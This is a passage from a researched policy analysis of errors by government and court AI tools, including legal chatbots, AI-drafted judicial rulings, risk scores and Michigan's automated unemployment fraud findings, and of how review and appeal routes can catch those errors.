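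According to the news report in the AI Incident Database, the team wrote 91 test questions, including which form a user should file, and the developer worked to limit the answers to the court's own probate documents. The *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader's Advantage Podcast Episode* notes that the court released AVA in January 2026. Waiting was reasonable because a court's users have every reason to trust it. But a test of this size can't show 100% accuracy, since AVA's true error rate could still have been about 3% even if it had answered all 91 questions correctly.

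The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that New York City left its MyCity chatbot online after the public learned of its errors. The city had launched it in 2023 to answer business owners' questions. When journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested it the following year, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told businesses they could take a share of their workers' tips, according to Vice's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*. A contractor quoted by The Markup recalled that "How do we get to yes?" had always been city officials' attitude to concerns.

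Nearly two years later, a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would close the chatbot. In remarks about the city's budget gap, he complained that it cost around half a million dollars. His office did not yet have a date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The cost seems to have mattered at least as much to the decision as the wrong answers.

An operator is more likely to act on errors if it has decided in advance when to stop the chatbot from answering. The charity's rule could be to take a topic offline the same day a serious error is confirmed, and to keep it offline until a lawyer has corrected the source and someone has repeated the test. Until then, users would see a phone number and the approved text. Switching off one topic is much easier to justify to a board or a mayor than closing the whole service.

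### What GOV.UK Chat's 90% covers

GOV.UK Chat has the most detailed published record of these five. Its first prototype dates from July 2023, and early testing showed weaknesses in accuracy and safety. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two later pilots, one on the web, where 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions, and one in the app, where 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%.

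Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. The team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. In its account, the team doesn't say how much of the final grading was automated or how many of the errors were serious.

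The tool also answered only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the answers it gave, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9% got an inaccurate one and 12% got none.

The team reports that inaccurate answers often deal with only part of a question. Omitting a condition can do as much harm as inventing a rule. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by LITRG, a group that campaigns on tax for people with low incomes, describes asking the chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said it would not, omitting that tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. LITRG's tests suggested that accuracy on tax questions was below 90%, though it acknowledges that its sample was much smaller than the team's.

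The order of an answer matters too. LITRG told the chatbot about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the winter heating payment had to be paid back. The chatbot began with a confident "No" and only later suggested checking total income. Repayment depends on total income, and other income could take the person over the £35,000 threshold. Someone who read only the first line would have been misled. A legal chatbot should state the condition in its first sentence, as in "Not if your total income is below £35,000."

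That "No" also shows how unreliable a ban on advice can be. GOV.UK Chat sorts questions by type so that it can turn away requests for advice, and a second model checks each reply for advice before the user sees it. Yet it gave this user a personal verdict. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that it repeatedly refused to tell the writer how to reduce inheritance tax, even after she rephrased the question. Dan Neidle, a tax expert, told The Times that the chatbot "gives the impression it provides advice". LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that it had told him a childcare scheme had no upper income limit, although parents lose eligibility at a well-known threshold of £100,000.

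The team released the chatbot carefully, putting it in the government's app on 26 March 2026 without publicity to watch real use before the official launch on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Automated monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. At four minutes a question, reading all the questions and answers would have taken about four full-time staff over the seven weeks. A national government could afford that during a launch, and the reading would have shown whether the flags were catching the serious errors.

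### What a user can do after a wrong answer

The tenant who learns on day eight that the court has entered a default judgment against her should go to the court before she complains to anyone. She can ask it to set the judgment aside and, if an eviction date is near, to postpone the eviction while it decides. In American federal courts, Rule 60(b) allows relief from a judgment for "mistake, inadvertence, surprise, or excusable neglect". Many states have similar rules, though the time allowed in eviction cases may be very short. Judges generally want to know why she was late, how quickly she acted once she found out, and whether she has a defence.

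A screenshot of the chatbot's answer would support her explanation, but it may not be enough if the summons gave the correct date, because a judge could decide that she should have relied on the summons. Her argument is stronger if the wrong date came from the court's own chatbot. The service can help by giving her a dated copy of the conversation and a signed statement that the answer was wrong, and it should be able to do this within a day.

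LITRG recommends taking a screenshot of any answer from GOV.UK Chat. The app saves a user's conversations for 90 days, and the government keeps its logs for 12 months. Other services may delete a conversation as soon as the user closes the page, so a legal chatbot should offer a button to save or email the conversation.

She should then report the error. GOV.UK Chat has a feedback option in a menu beside the text box, and LIA users can add a comment to their star rating. How soon a report leads to a correction depends on the system. GOV.UK Chat covers so many pages that its developers avoid fixes aimed at single questions, whereas staff at a legal aid organisation can edit a document the same afternoon. The report form should include a field for any deadline the user faces, and reports that list one should go to a lawyer.

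A user can also ask to speak to a person, if the service offers that. Some people in the GOV.UK Chat pilots wanted an adviser who could see their records, which the tool doesn't offer. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer users to the right department's support staff within the same chat.

A formal complaint can lead to an apology, a correction or sometimes a payment. According to DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat, there is no appeal process because the tool makes no decisions. A user can still complain to the department. If its reply doesn't satisfy her, she can ask her MP to refer the complaint to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who can recommend compensation.

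According to Which?, a taxpayer who relies on wrong information usually still owes the tax and may face a penalty. HMRC, the tax authority, may be bound by its own wrong advice only if relying on that advice was reasonable and enforcing the law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power. HMRC considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it influenced what the taxpayer did, and whether she would lose money. Because GOV.UK Chat keeps telling users to check the official guidance, Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to overturn a penalty.

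### Can the user claim compensation?

The best-known ruling against a chatbot's operator is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on his ticket. He bought full-price tickets, flew and applied. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page stating this policy.

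Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told the passenger. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the argument seemed to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that harms them when they reasonably rely on it. It awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

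The ruling does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia, but its reasoning is a useful guide to what the tenant would have to prove against a free legal service.

| What the claimant must show | Air Canada | A free legal service with a disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The statement is the operator's | The chatbot was part of the airline's website | Probably the same |
| The operator owed a duty of care | The duty came from a company's relationship with its customer | Less certain without payment, but stronger if the service invites people to rely on it |
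| The operator was careless | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate | Records of approved sources, tests and reviews help the service; a known error left online hurts it |
| Relying on the answer was reasonable | Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another | The disclaimer weakens the claim, as does a correct date on the summons |
| The answer caused a loss | The extra cost of the fare | She must show that she would probably have kept her home if she had answered in time |

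Someone who gives information for free can still be liable for it, at least in English law. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care over a credit reference it gave without charge. The bank still won, because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Parliament has since limited such disclaimers, and courts can disregard one that is unreasonable or unfair.

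Users of GOV.UK Chat have to accept terms that make them responsible for checking its answers, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025). As far as the law allows, the *GOV.UK app terms and conditions* rule out any guarantee that the information is accurate. They also exclude liability for loss, except where they expressly state otherwise. Such terms are easier to defend when users can do the checking themselves, as when each answer links to a short official page, than when a legal aid chatbot tells a tenant with no lawyer to confirm her deadline with one.

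Public bodies may have stronger legal protection than charities. American governments and courts often have immunities that an airline lacks, so a tenant misled by a court's chatbot may find it easier to get the judgment set aside than to get money. Kevin Kim, who ran New York City's small business department, mentioned the Air Canada case at a public event and said, "That can't happen to government," but he was talking about the loss of public trust, not legal immunity.

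## Review by judges, tribunals and benefits officials

When a judge signs an AI-drafted ruling, it becomes her decision. If she misses an error, the order binds both sides until someone with the power to change it does so. By contrast, if a duty lawyer misses a wrong date in a chatbot's reply to a tenant, the tenant may still notice that her court papers give a different one. A judge who signs without examining the case has let the system decide it, even if the court calls the draft a suggestion.

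A judge is in some ways better placed than an adviser's supervisor to review a draft. She has full authority to reject it, has often heard the witnesses, and usually has to give reasons. But she may be short of time and may have no view of her own to compare with the draft.

A judge's catch rate is also harder to measure. Anyone can look up an eviction deadline, but two good judges may disagree about whether a worker had good cause to quit. A court can't plant faulty drafts in live cases, because a missed error could become a real order. It could instead give its officials files from closed cases, with drafts that overlook a document or cite a repealed rule, and count how many of these drafts they catch.

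### Should the judge form a view before she sees the draft?

The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing Learned Hand, a tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, objects that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. A judge outside the pilot told the newspaper that even a draft she didn't adopt would become her "reference point".

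The court replies that research attorneys and law clerks have always summarised cases and drafted rulings for judges. Hochman accepts this, and says their drafts influence judges in the same way. But a judge can ask a clerk which part of the draft the clerk was unsure about, or what the losing side's best argument was. The judge can ask an AI system the same questions, but its answers are further outputs that someone has to check.

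The best argument for letting judges use AI before they read the file is that people are waiting for decisions. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand and used to clerk for a federal judge, told the Los Angeles Times that some of his cases had waited almost a year until he could find five hours for the motions. Much of a judge's work on such a case is reading, so if she has to read everything before she opens the AI's summary, the tool mainly saves her time on writing. An early summary may also lead her to a fact on page 300 that she would have missed.

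A judge who forms her own view before reading an AI draft can compare the two. But using AI late also carries a risk, because judges sometimes discover that a conclusion is wrong when they try to write the reasons for it. A judge who decides quickly and has the AI write persuasive reasons loses that chance to catch a mistake.

Whether an official decides an appeal before or after reading an AI tool's draft can affect how many wrong rulings she issues. As an invented example, suppose she and the tool, each working alone, reach the right result in 90 of 100 appeals, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she reads the drafts first and signs nearly all of them, she issues about 10 wrong rulings. If she decides first, she and the tool will disagree in 18 cases and agree on the wrong result in one. If she then reopens the 18 files and gets two-thirds of them right, she issues seven wrong rulings.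 If she only guesses in those 18, she issues about 10, the same as when she reads the drafts first.

Forming a view before seeing the tool's output helps an official only if she rechecks the file when her view differs from that output. The real gain is probably smaller, since a missing document can mislead both the official and the tool.

In most cases, a workable compromise is for the judge or official to write a short note, like the duty lawyer's, before she opens the draft. The note records the likely result and the finding it depends on. She can then ask the system for the evidence against that finding, with page references, since this is the part of the case she is most likely to neglect.

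### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's employment agency has built a tool with Google that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes how an appeal would move through it:

1. A referee, the state employee who decides the appeal, holds a hearing at which all sides present evidence and testimony.
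2. The tool reviews the information from the hearing, including any documents, and checks the relevant Nevada laws and regulations.
3. It produces a ruling in about five minutes.
4. Staff review the ruling, which can take 10 to 30 minutes.
5. The referee signs it.

These steps are in a sensible order, because the referee has heard the witnesses before the draft exists and has probably formed an impression by then. She could record that impression before opening the draft, with almost no extra work.

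The time saved depends on the case. The agency says the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours without AI. With the tool, drafting and review together would take 15 to 35 minutes. The simplest appeals would take longer, but the tool would save more than two hours on a three-hour appeal, provided that half an hour is enough to review it.

Thirty minutes may not be enough for a referee to check a draft against the full hearing. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour-long hearing produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes 36 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The referee therefore has to rely partly on her memory of the hearing. She can still do a useful check in 30 minutes if she opens every document the parties filed, looks up the law the draft relies on and reads the testimony on the disputed point.

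Staff tested the tool on old appeals, and at times it referred to the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, says both faults have been fixed. If the tool missed a doctor's letter, for example, the omission would hurt the claimant unless the referee remembered the letter or opened the file.

#### What the 90% requirement measures

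The contract, which the state approved in August 2024, requires 90% of decisions to be correct in the judgment of state workers. The state wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher.

"Correct" could mean that the tool reached the right result, or that it reached the right result for the right reasons. A ruling that grants benefits to an eligible worker but cites the wrong law might count as correct in the first sense, but it would be vulnerable if the employer challenged it in court. Sewell gives possible court proceedings as a reason accuracy matters.

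If staff treat the original rulings in old appeals as the right answers, the test will also count a tool as correct when it repeats a past referee's mistake. The score needs a baseline too. In a hypothetical set of old appeals where referees upheld the agency 80% of the time, a tool that always favored the agency would score 80% regardless of the facts of each case.

Nevada could get a more informative figure by asking referees who had not seen the draft or the old ruling to decide a random sample of these appeals. It should count wrongful denials separately from wrongful payments, because a tool that makes 10 errors in 100 appeals is unacceptable if all 10 are against workers.

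#### Consent and results

The agency does not ask claimants for consent before their appeals go through the tool. State senator Dina Neal objects that the state is contracting away citizens' rights without their knowledge. Consent would protect claimants only if they could refuse without a penalty, such as a longer wait for benefits they need to pay rent. Notice would be easier to provide and probably more useful. A claimant who knows that software drafted the ruling, and which documents it used, can check whether it left any out, such as a doctor's letter.

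Another senator, Skip Daly, doubts the savings and expects referees to relax: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." The agency also has less need to save time than when it began, because the pandemic backlog of appeals has subsided. In the agency's favour, it delayed the launch when accuracy fell short, and it dropped a separate plan to use AI for invoicing when the benefits did not appear. When the newspaper published its report, the agency had spent about $1.1 million of the appeals project's $2.6 million.

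Nevada does not appear to have published results from live appeals since the planned launch in 2026. An earlier award entry, Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service*, claims that the tool cut decision times by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency. The newspaper later described the project as still weeks from use, so these gains are very unlikely to come from rulings issued to claimants. The entry also wrongly attributes the timeliness standards for these appeals to the Department of Justice, when the Department of Labor sets them.

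The entry describes a "virtuous cycle" in which referees' decisions and feedback improve the AI. This works only if the referees catch the AI's mistakes. When a referee signs a faulty draft, her signature counts as evidence that the draft was right, and the system may learn to repeat the fault. The agency should therefore improve the tool using only rulings that someone has independently rechecked.

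### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

The Los Angeles pilot began in February 2026, runs into early 2027 and costs about $314,000. It gave half a dozen civil judges access to the tool. Riverside County is paying $10,000 for a smaller test, in which research attorneys mainly use the tool to write memos for judges. Klapper says courts in 10 states use the tool, and Michigan's Supreme Court has used it since summer 2025 to review applications for permission to appeal.

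Los Angeles requires its judges to review and edit a draft before adopting it as a tentative ruling. The tool links its citations to the sources, and a feature called Deep Verify checks each sentence of a draft against them. These features should make invented cases easy to catch, but they are less likely to reveal that the draft left out the losing side's best argument.

Learned Hand can also imitate a judge's writing style from samples. Judges may like this, but it could weaken their review. A draft in a judge's own voice may feel like something she has already thought through, and it lacks the unfamiliar style that would remind her that someone else wrote it.

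In many California civil courts, the judge posts a tentative ruling before the hearing. This gives the parties some protection, because a lawyer who finds a mistake can challenge it before the ruling becomes final. People without lawyers are less likely to notice a mistake, and the parties may not know that AI wrote the draft.

Accounts of the pilot conflict on whether it affects real cases. The Los Angeles Times reports that some judges have started using the tool to help draft rulings. The court told CalMatters, a news organisation that obtained the contract, that it tests the tool only on motions judges have already decided and is months or years from putting such a tool into service. The contract allows tests on live cases, and both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know the tool is being tested on their cases.

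The contract also covers possible uses in criminal, family and probate cases. These include motions to suppress, which determine whether the prosecution may use a piece of evidence, and motions for relief by people who have been convicted. Los Angeles officials would not detail the criteria for deciding whether such an expansion is safe. Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published results when CalMatters reported on the pilot.

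Two judges told CalMatters that the leaders of the court's criminal branch had suggested using the tool for petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. One judge understood that the tool might write tentative decisions on whether a petition should advance. The court's chief executive denied any such plan, but the court confirmed that the contract would allow it.

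These petitions would be a poor place to start, because they often depend on what a remark meant in context, and an early denial could end a prisoner's case before he has a lawyer.

The court could settle some of the doubt by publishing its test. The test could use motions that have already been decided, particularly those where an appeal court later reversed the judge. A tool that merely imitates trial judges will tend to repeat the error in these cases, and the court can see whether its reviewers would have stopped it. The court should publish the results for each type of motion and state what result would lead it to end the pilot.

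### A federal order with invented parties

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order (a short-term emergency order) against a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It quoted phrases that are not in the law and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

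The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that kept the original date. When the state asked him to restore the first version to the public record and address the errors, he refused and called them clerical, according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

Wingate (2025) explained the errors in October, after Senator Grassley (2025) wrote to him about them. He said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to synthesise public information from the case record, and that the court had then published the clerk's early draft by mistake, before the usual reviews. He called this "a lapse in human oversight". He did not say in his letter whether he had read the draft.

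Wingate also said that a second law clerk now reviews every draft independently before it reaches him, and that staff print each cited case from the legal database Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. These are good checks, but apparently nobody applied them to the order he had already corrected. That order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeal decision, which reporters from Mississippi Today had been unable to find. Wingate had incorporated the corrected order into a longer-lasting injunction in August 2025, and the false citation was still there when the appeal judges heard argument the following year.

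On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court set aside the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors". Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, notes that one of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, so the harshest criticism comes from the other two. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The plaintiffs could still ask for a rehearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

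The evidence that review failed is much stronger than the evidence that AI changed the result. News From The States reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer argued at the appeal hearing that it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Smith also found that Wingate had misread the law, and suggested that his "AI agent" might be to blame. But judges can misread precedents without using AI, and Wingate admitted only that a clerk had used it on the early draft. The appeal court relied on that account.

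Wingate also mishandled the withdrawn order. He said he removed it so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it in later cases. His concern was reasonable, but the appeal judges could examine the original only because the state had attached a copy to another filing, and Smith called the court "lucky" to have it. A court can avoid both problems by leaving a faulty order on the record and marking every page as withdrawn.

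On the same day Wingate withdrew his order, another federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in an unrelated case. The opinion had misstated the outcomes of cases and contained false quotations, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

### A Georgia order that one side apparently wrote

A judge can sign an unchecked AI draft even if no one at the court used AI. American judges often ask the winning side's lawyer, who may have used AI, to draft the order, and then sign it with or without changes.

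Nimat Shahid's husband obtained a divorce in Georgia in 2022 after notifying her only through a published notice. She had moved to Texas and asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. On appeal, Watkins (2025) observed in *Shahid v. Esaam* that the husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, appeared to have written the order.

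Of the 15 citations in the lawyer's appeal brief, 11 were to invented cases or to real cases that had nothing to do with the point. She cited one of the invented cases to support her request that the wife pay her fees. The appeals court fined her $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It suspected AI but did not determine who or what had put the false cases into the trial court's order.

The false citations also changed how the appeal court treated the order. Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law when there is no transcript of the hearing, and the wife had not supplied one. The court held that an order based on two non-existent cases had lost that presumption. In June 2025 it set the order aside and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. The wife still had no valid ruling 20 months after her request.

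The judge could have found the problem by searching for two case names. A draft from one side needs closer review than a clerk's, because its author wants a particular result. A court that accepts such drafts could require the lawyer to attach the cited passages, and could give the other side a few days to object before the judge signs.

In both Georgia and Mississippi, the losing side's lawyers first exposed the false material. They knew the case and had a strong reason to read the order closely. A worker who loses an unemployment appeal often has no lawyer to check the decision, so a benefits agency can't assume that someone will find the errors its referees miss.

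### What courts require of their own judges

Several courts and public bodies now have rules or guidance on judges' use of AI. They agree that the judge remains responsible for the decision, and differ mainly on whether judges may use AI to help make it and whether they must tell the parties that they used AI.

California's Rule 10.430, in force since September 2025, requires any court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify the AI's output and correct mistakes. But the rule applies to judges only when they are doing work other than deciding cases. Standard 10.80, which is advisory, covers their use of AI in deciding cases.

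California's disclosure requirement is also narrow. The Los Angeles and Riverside policies require disclosure only when generative AI writes an entire document. Los Angeles requires judges to edit every draft, so their rulings would usually be exempt from disclosure, since changing even one sentence is enough. The advisory standard only recommends that judges consider telling people they used AI.

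The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, 11 days after Wingate's first order. It warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance accepts AI for tasks such as summarising text but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis. Canada's Federal Court took the most cautious approach, promising in 2023 not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published guidelines for courts worldwide. Their 15 principles treat AI as a support for judges, not a replacement.

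| Source | May AI help to decide a case? | Must the judge disclose its use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's Rule 10.430 | Does not cover judges' work in deciding cases | Yes, for public documents made entirely by AI |
| California's Standard 10.80 | Yes, with reasonable steps to verify the output | No, but the judge should consider it |
| US federal interim guidance | Cautions against delegating the decision | No, but users should consider it |
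| England and Wales | Not recommended for legal research or analysis | Generally no |
| Federal Court of Canada (2023) | Not without public consultation | The public would learn of it through the consultation |
| UNESCO | As support only | Calls for transparency |

None of these would reliably have stopped the errors in Mississippi, where the chambers already had a review process but did not put the draft through it. Courts need a way to enforce rules that tell judges to verify their work. The court's filing system could reject an order until a named person has confirmed that each cited case exists and that each party named in the order appears in the case record. Software can do most of the second check by comparing the names in the order with those in the record.

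When a court uses AI on a case, a notice naming the tool and its task, such as summarising the motions or drafting the ruling, would show the losing party where to look for errors. One reasonable objection is that the notice might encourage every losing party to appeal. Another is that judges do not reveal which paragraphs a clerk drafted. But the parties know that clerks exist and roughly what they do, and they may not know either about an AI tool that the court is still testing.

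### An arbitrator that both sides agree to use

Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private dispute-resolution body, has offered an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties want decided on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The system analyses the claims and evidence, and the parties can check whether its summary has captured their positions. It then drafts an award with reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award.

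Benefits agencies could adopt the step in which the parties check the summary. The claimant with the doctor's letter would see at once if a summary of the facts in her case left the letter out, whereas a referee might not. The check also comes before the system proposes a result, so nobody has to argue against a ruling that already looks finished. Agencies would have to write the summary in plain language and offer help by phone, because many claimants are less used to such documents than construction firms are.

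Unlike a Nevada referee, the human arbitrator holds no hearing, so she may first learn about the case from the system's account of it. Her review matters more than a trial judge's, because American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award for a mistake of law. She should read the parties' own statements before she opens the draft. Figures on how often human arbitrators change the result, and how often they are right to, would help firms decide whether to agree to this process.

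### Older evidence from risk scores

Judges had to decide how far to trust software long before language models could draft rulings. In many American courts, they see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a high risk score from a commercial tool called COMPAS. The tool's maker kept the method secret, so Loomis could not test how the tool had produced his score. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as they did not treat them as decisive, and required written warnings about the tool's limits, including doubts about its treatment of minority offenders.

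The court accepted the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but no one, including him, could check this afterwards. A record of the sentence he intended before seeing the score would have been better evidence.

The court in *Loomis* assumed that judges would know when to discount a score. Later field studies suggest that judges discount scores often and poorly. Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the requirement increased releases only slightly, and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with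 the same moderate score.

Judges sometimes had defensible reasons to depart from a score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where the scores rated young people as high-risk. Judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency, as the law has long done, so a judge who departed from the score may have been pursuing a different aim rather than misjudging risk. The researchers found that using the scores led to no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

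The most direct test of the quality of overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), in which Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared the bail decisions in which judges overrode an algorithm with what the algorithm would have achieved. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better. Some judges can evidently identify the cases the algorithm gets wrong, but a court can't assume that its own judges are among them.

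These studies probably understate how much a drafted ruling influences a judge. She can reject a risk score in a sentence with little extra work, but if she rejects a draft, she may have to spend the afternoon writing a new one.

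## Building an appeal route

A right of appeal helps a benefits claimant only if she hears about the decision in time, can find out what was wrong with it, and reaches someone who will change it. In Michigan, people accused of unemployment fraud could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeal commission and the courts. Even so, tens of thousands of wrong findings stood until the agency looked for them itself.

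### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which opened to claimants in October 2013, was rule-based software that compared claimants' reports with employers' records. One of its methods spread a person's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Suppose a welder earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and truthfully reports no income for the other eight. Averaging gives him $500 in every week, so he appears to have hidden eight weeks of wages.

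MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire. A claimant who did not return it, or who ticked certain answers, received a finding of fraud, according to the Sixth Circuit's 2023 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The claimants alleged that people had ten days to reply, that the form did not explain why the agency suspected them, and that it often went to online accounts they had stopped using, according to an earlier ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment.

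*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, describes what happened to Teddy Broe. He said the agency put its notices in an online account that he no longer opened because he no longer received benefits. The bill passed $8,000. He wrote to appeal in April 2015, and in May the agency took his tax refunds. It first rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered, decided in his favour that November and returned the money.

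The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. The percentages below come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the last column is calculated from them.

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
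| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | About 44,100 |

The final figure for the computer's errors, 85%, is better than the 93% that press reports and court papers often give, because the 93% comes from a partial review made public in December 2016 (Associated Press, 2017). The agency says that in most of the reversed cases the person had received benefits she was not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so neither percentage means that those people owed nothing.

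Human review can still leave many errors in place. In the investigators' cases, 44% of the findings were wrong even though a person had worked on each one. The error rate in the other group was 85%, but we can't credit the investigators with the whole difference, because the two groups may have included different kinds of cases.

The complaint does not describe every claimant's experience. By 2023 only four plaintiffs remained. The evidence showed that the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices naming the employer, the disputed period and the 30-day limit for a protest. The plaintiffs lost money months or years later. The Sixth Circuit held that two supervisors were immune from the claim because no earlier case had clearly ruled out such a procedure. The court did not decide whether the forms met the constitutional standard.

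Redress came slowly. The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million. On 29 January 2024, a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement of a class action over the seized money, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Triple Payouts Approved for Jobless Claims Stripped by Faulty AI* (2024) reports that just over 3,000 people will share the settlement, after more than eight years. The average share is at most about $6,700.

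Many others were too late, because the state's Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that people had to sue within six months of losing their money. The State of Michigan (2022) acknowledged that this ruling reduced the number who could be paid. People who had missed one deadline because of a bad notice could therefore miss this one too.

### The parts of a working appeal

To appeal, a claimant first has to know that a decision was made and that software had a part in it. When notice fails, it is usually because it was sent somewhere she has no reason to look. An agency may have this problem if many findings become final without any reply, or if people first call after losing money. It should mail a letter as well as update the online account, and the letter should say what the software did, for example that it read her file and recommended stopping the benefit.

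An appeal route also needs reasons that a claimant can answer. Someone told "You intentionally misled the agency" can only deny it, but someone told "Your employer's records show $500 for the week of 4 May, when you reported no income" can produce a payslip. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that state auditors told Michigan's agency that April to explain better why it was accusing people. When the reasons are poor, appeal letters tend to contain only general denials, and the real dispute first emerges at the hearing.

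She also needs the record behind those reasons. The Michigan plaintiffs alleged that the agency relied on data in an old computer system that claimants could not see. A common sign of this defect is that the appeal deadline passes before people receive the file they asked for.

The time limit for an appeal should run from the day the person receives the notice, and the agency should extend the deadline if it is slow to hand over the file. In a case before the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023), a claimant argued for a similar rule, saying that time should not run until she actually knew about the fraud findings. When a large share of appeals is rejected as late, the notice or the time limit is usually at fault, since few people choose to ignore a bill for thousands of dollars. People also need to be able to ask for help before the deadline passes. According to the Michigan plaintiffs, the state's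 auditor found that the agency left well over 90% of appeal-related calls unanswered.

The reviewer must have the power to change the result. When the agency told Grant Bauserman he owed $19,910, he protested in time. His case went to the state's hearing office, which sent it back to the agency that had accused him. When offices pass a case back and forth like this, it is a sign that nobody feels able to decide it. Reviewers who have the formal power to decide also need protection from pressure. The Michigan plaintiffs alleged that officials took some judges off fraud cases after the judges raised concerns, although no court had tested that claim at that stage.

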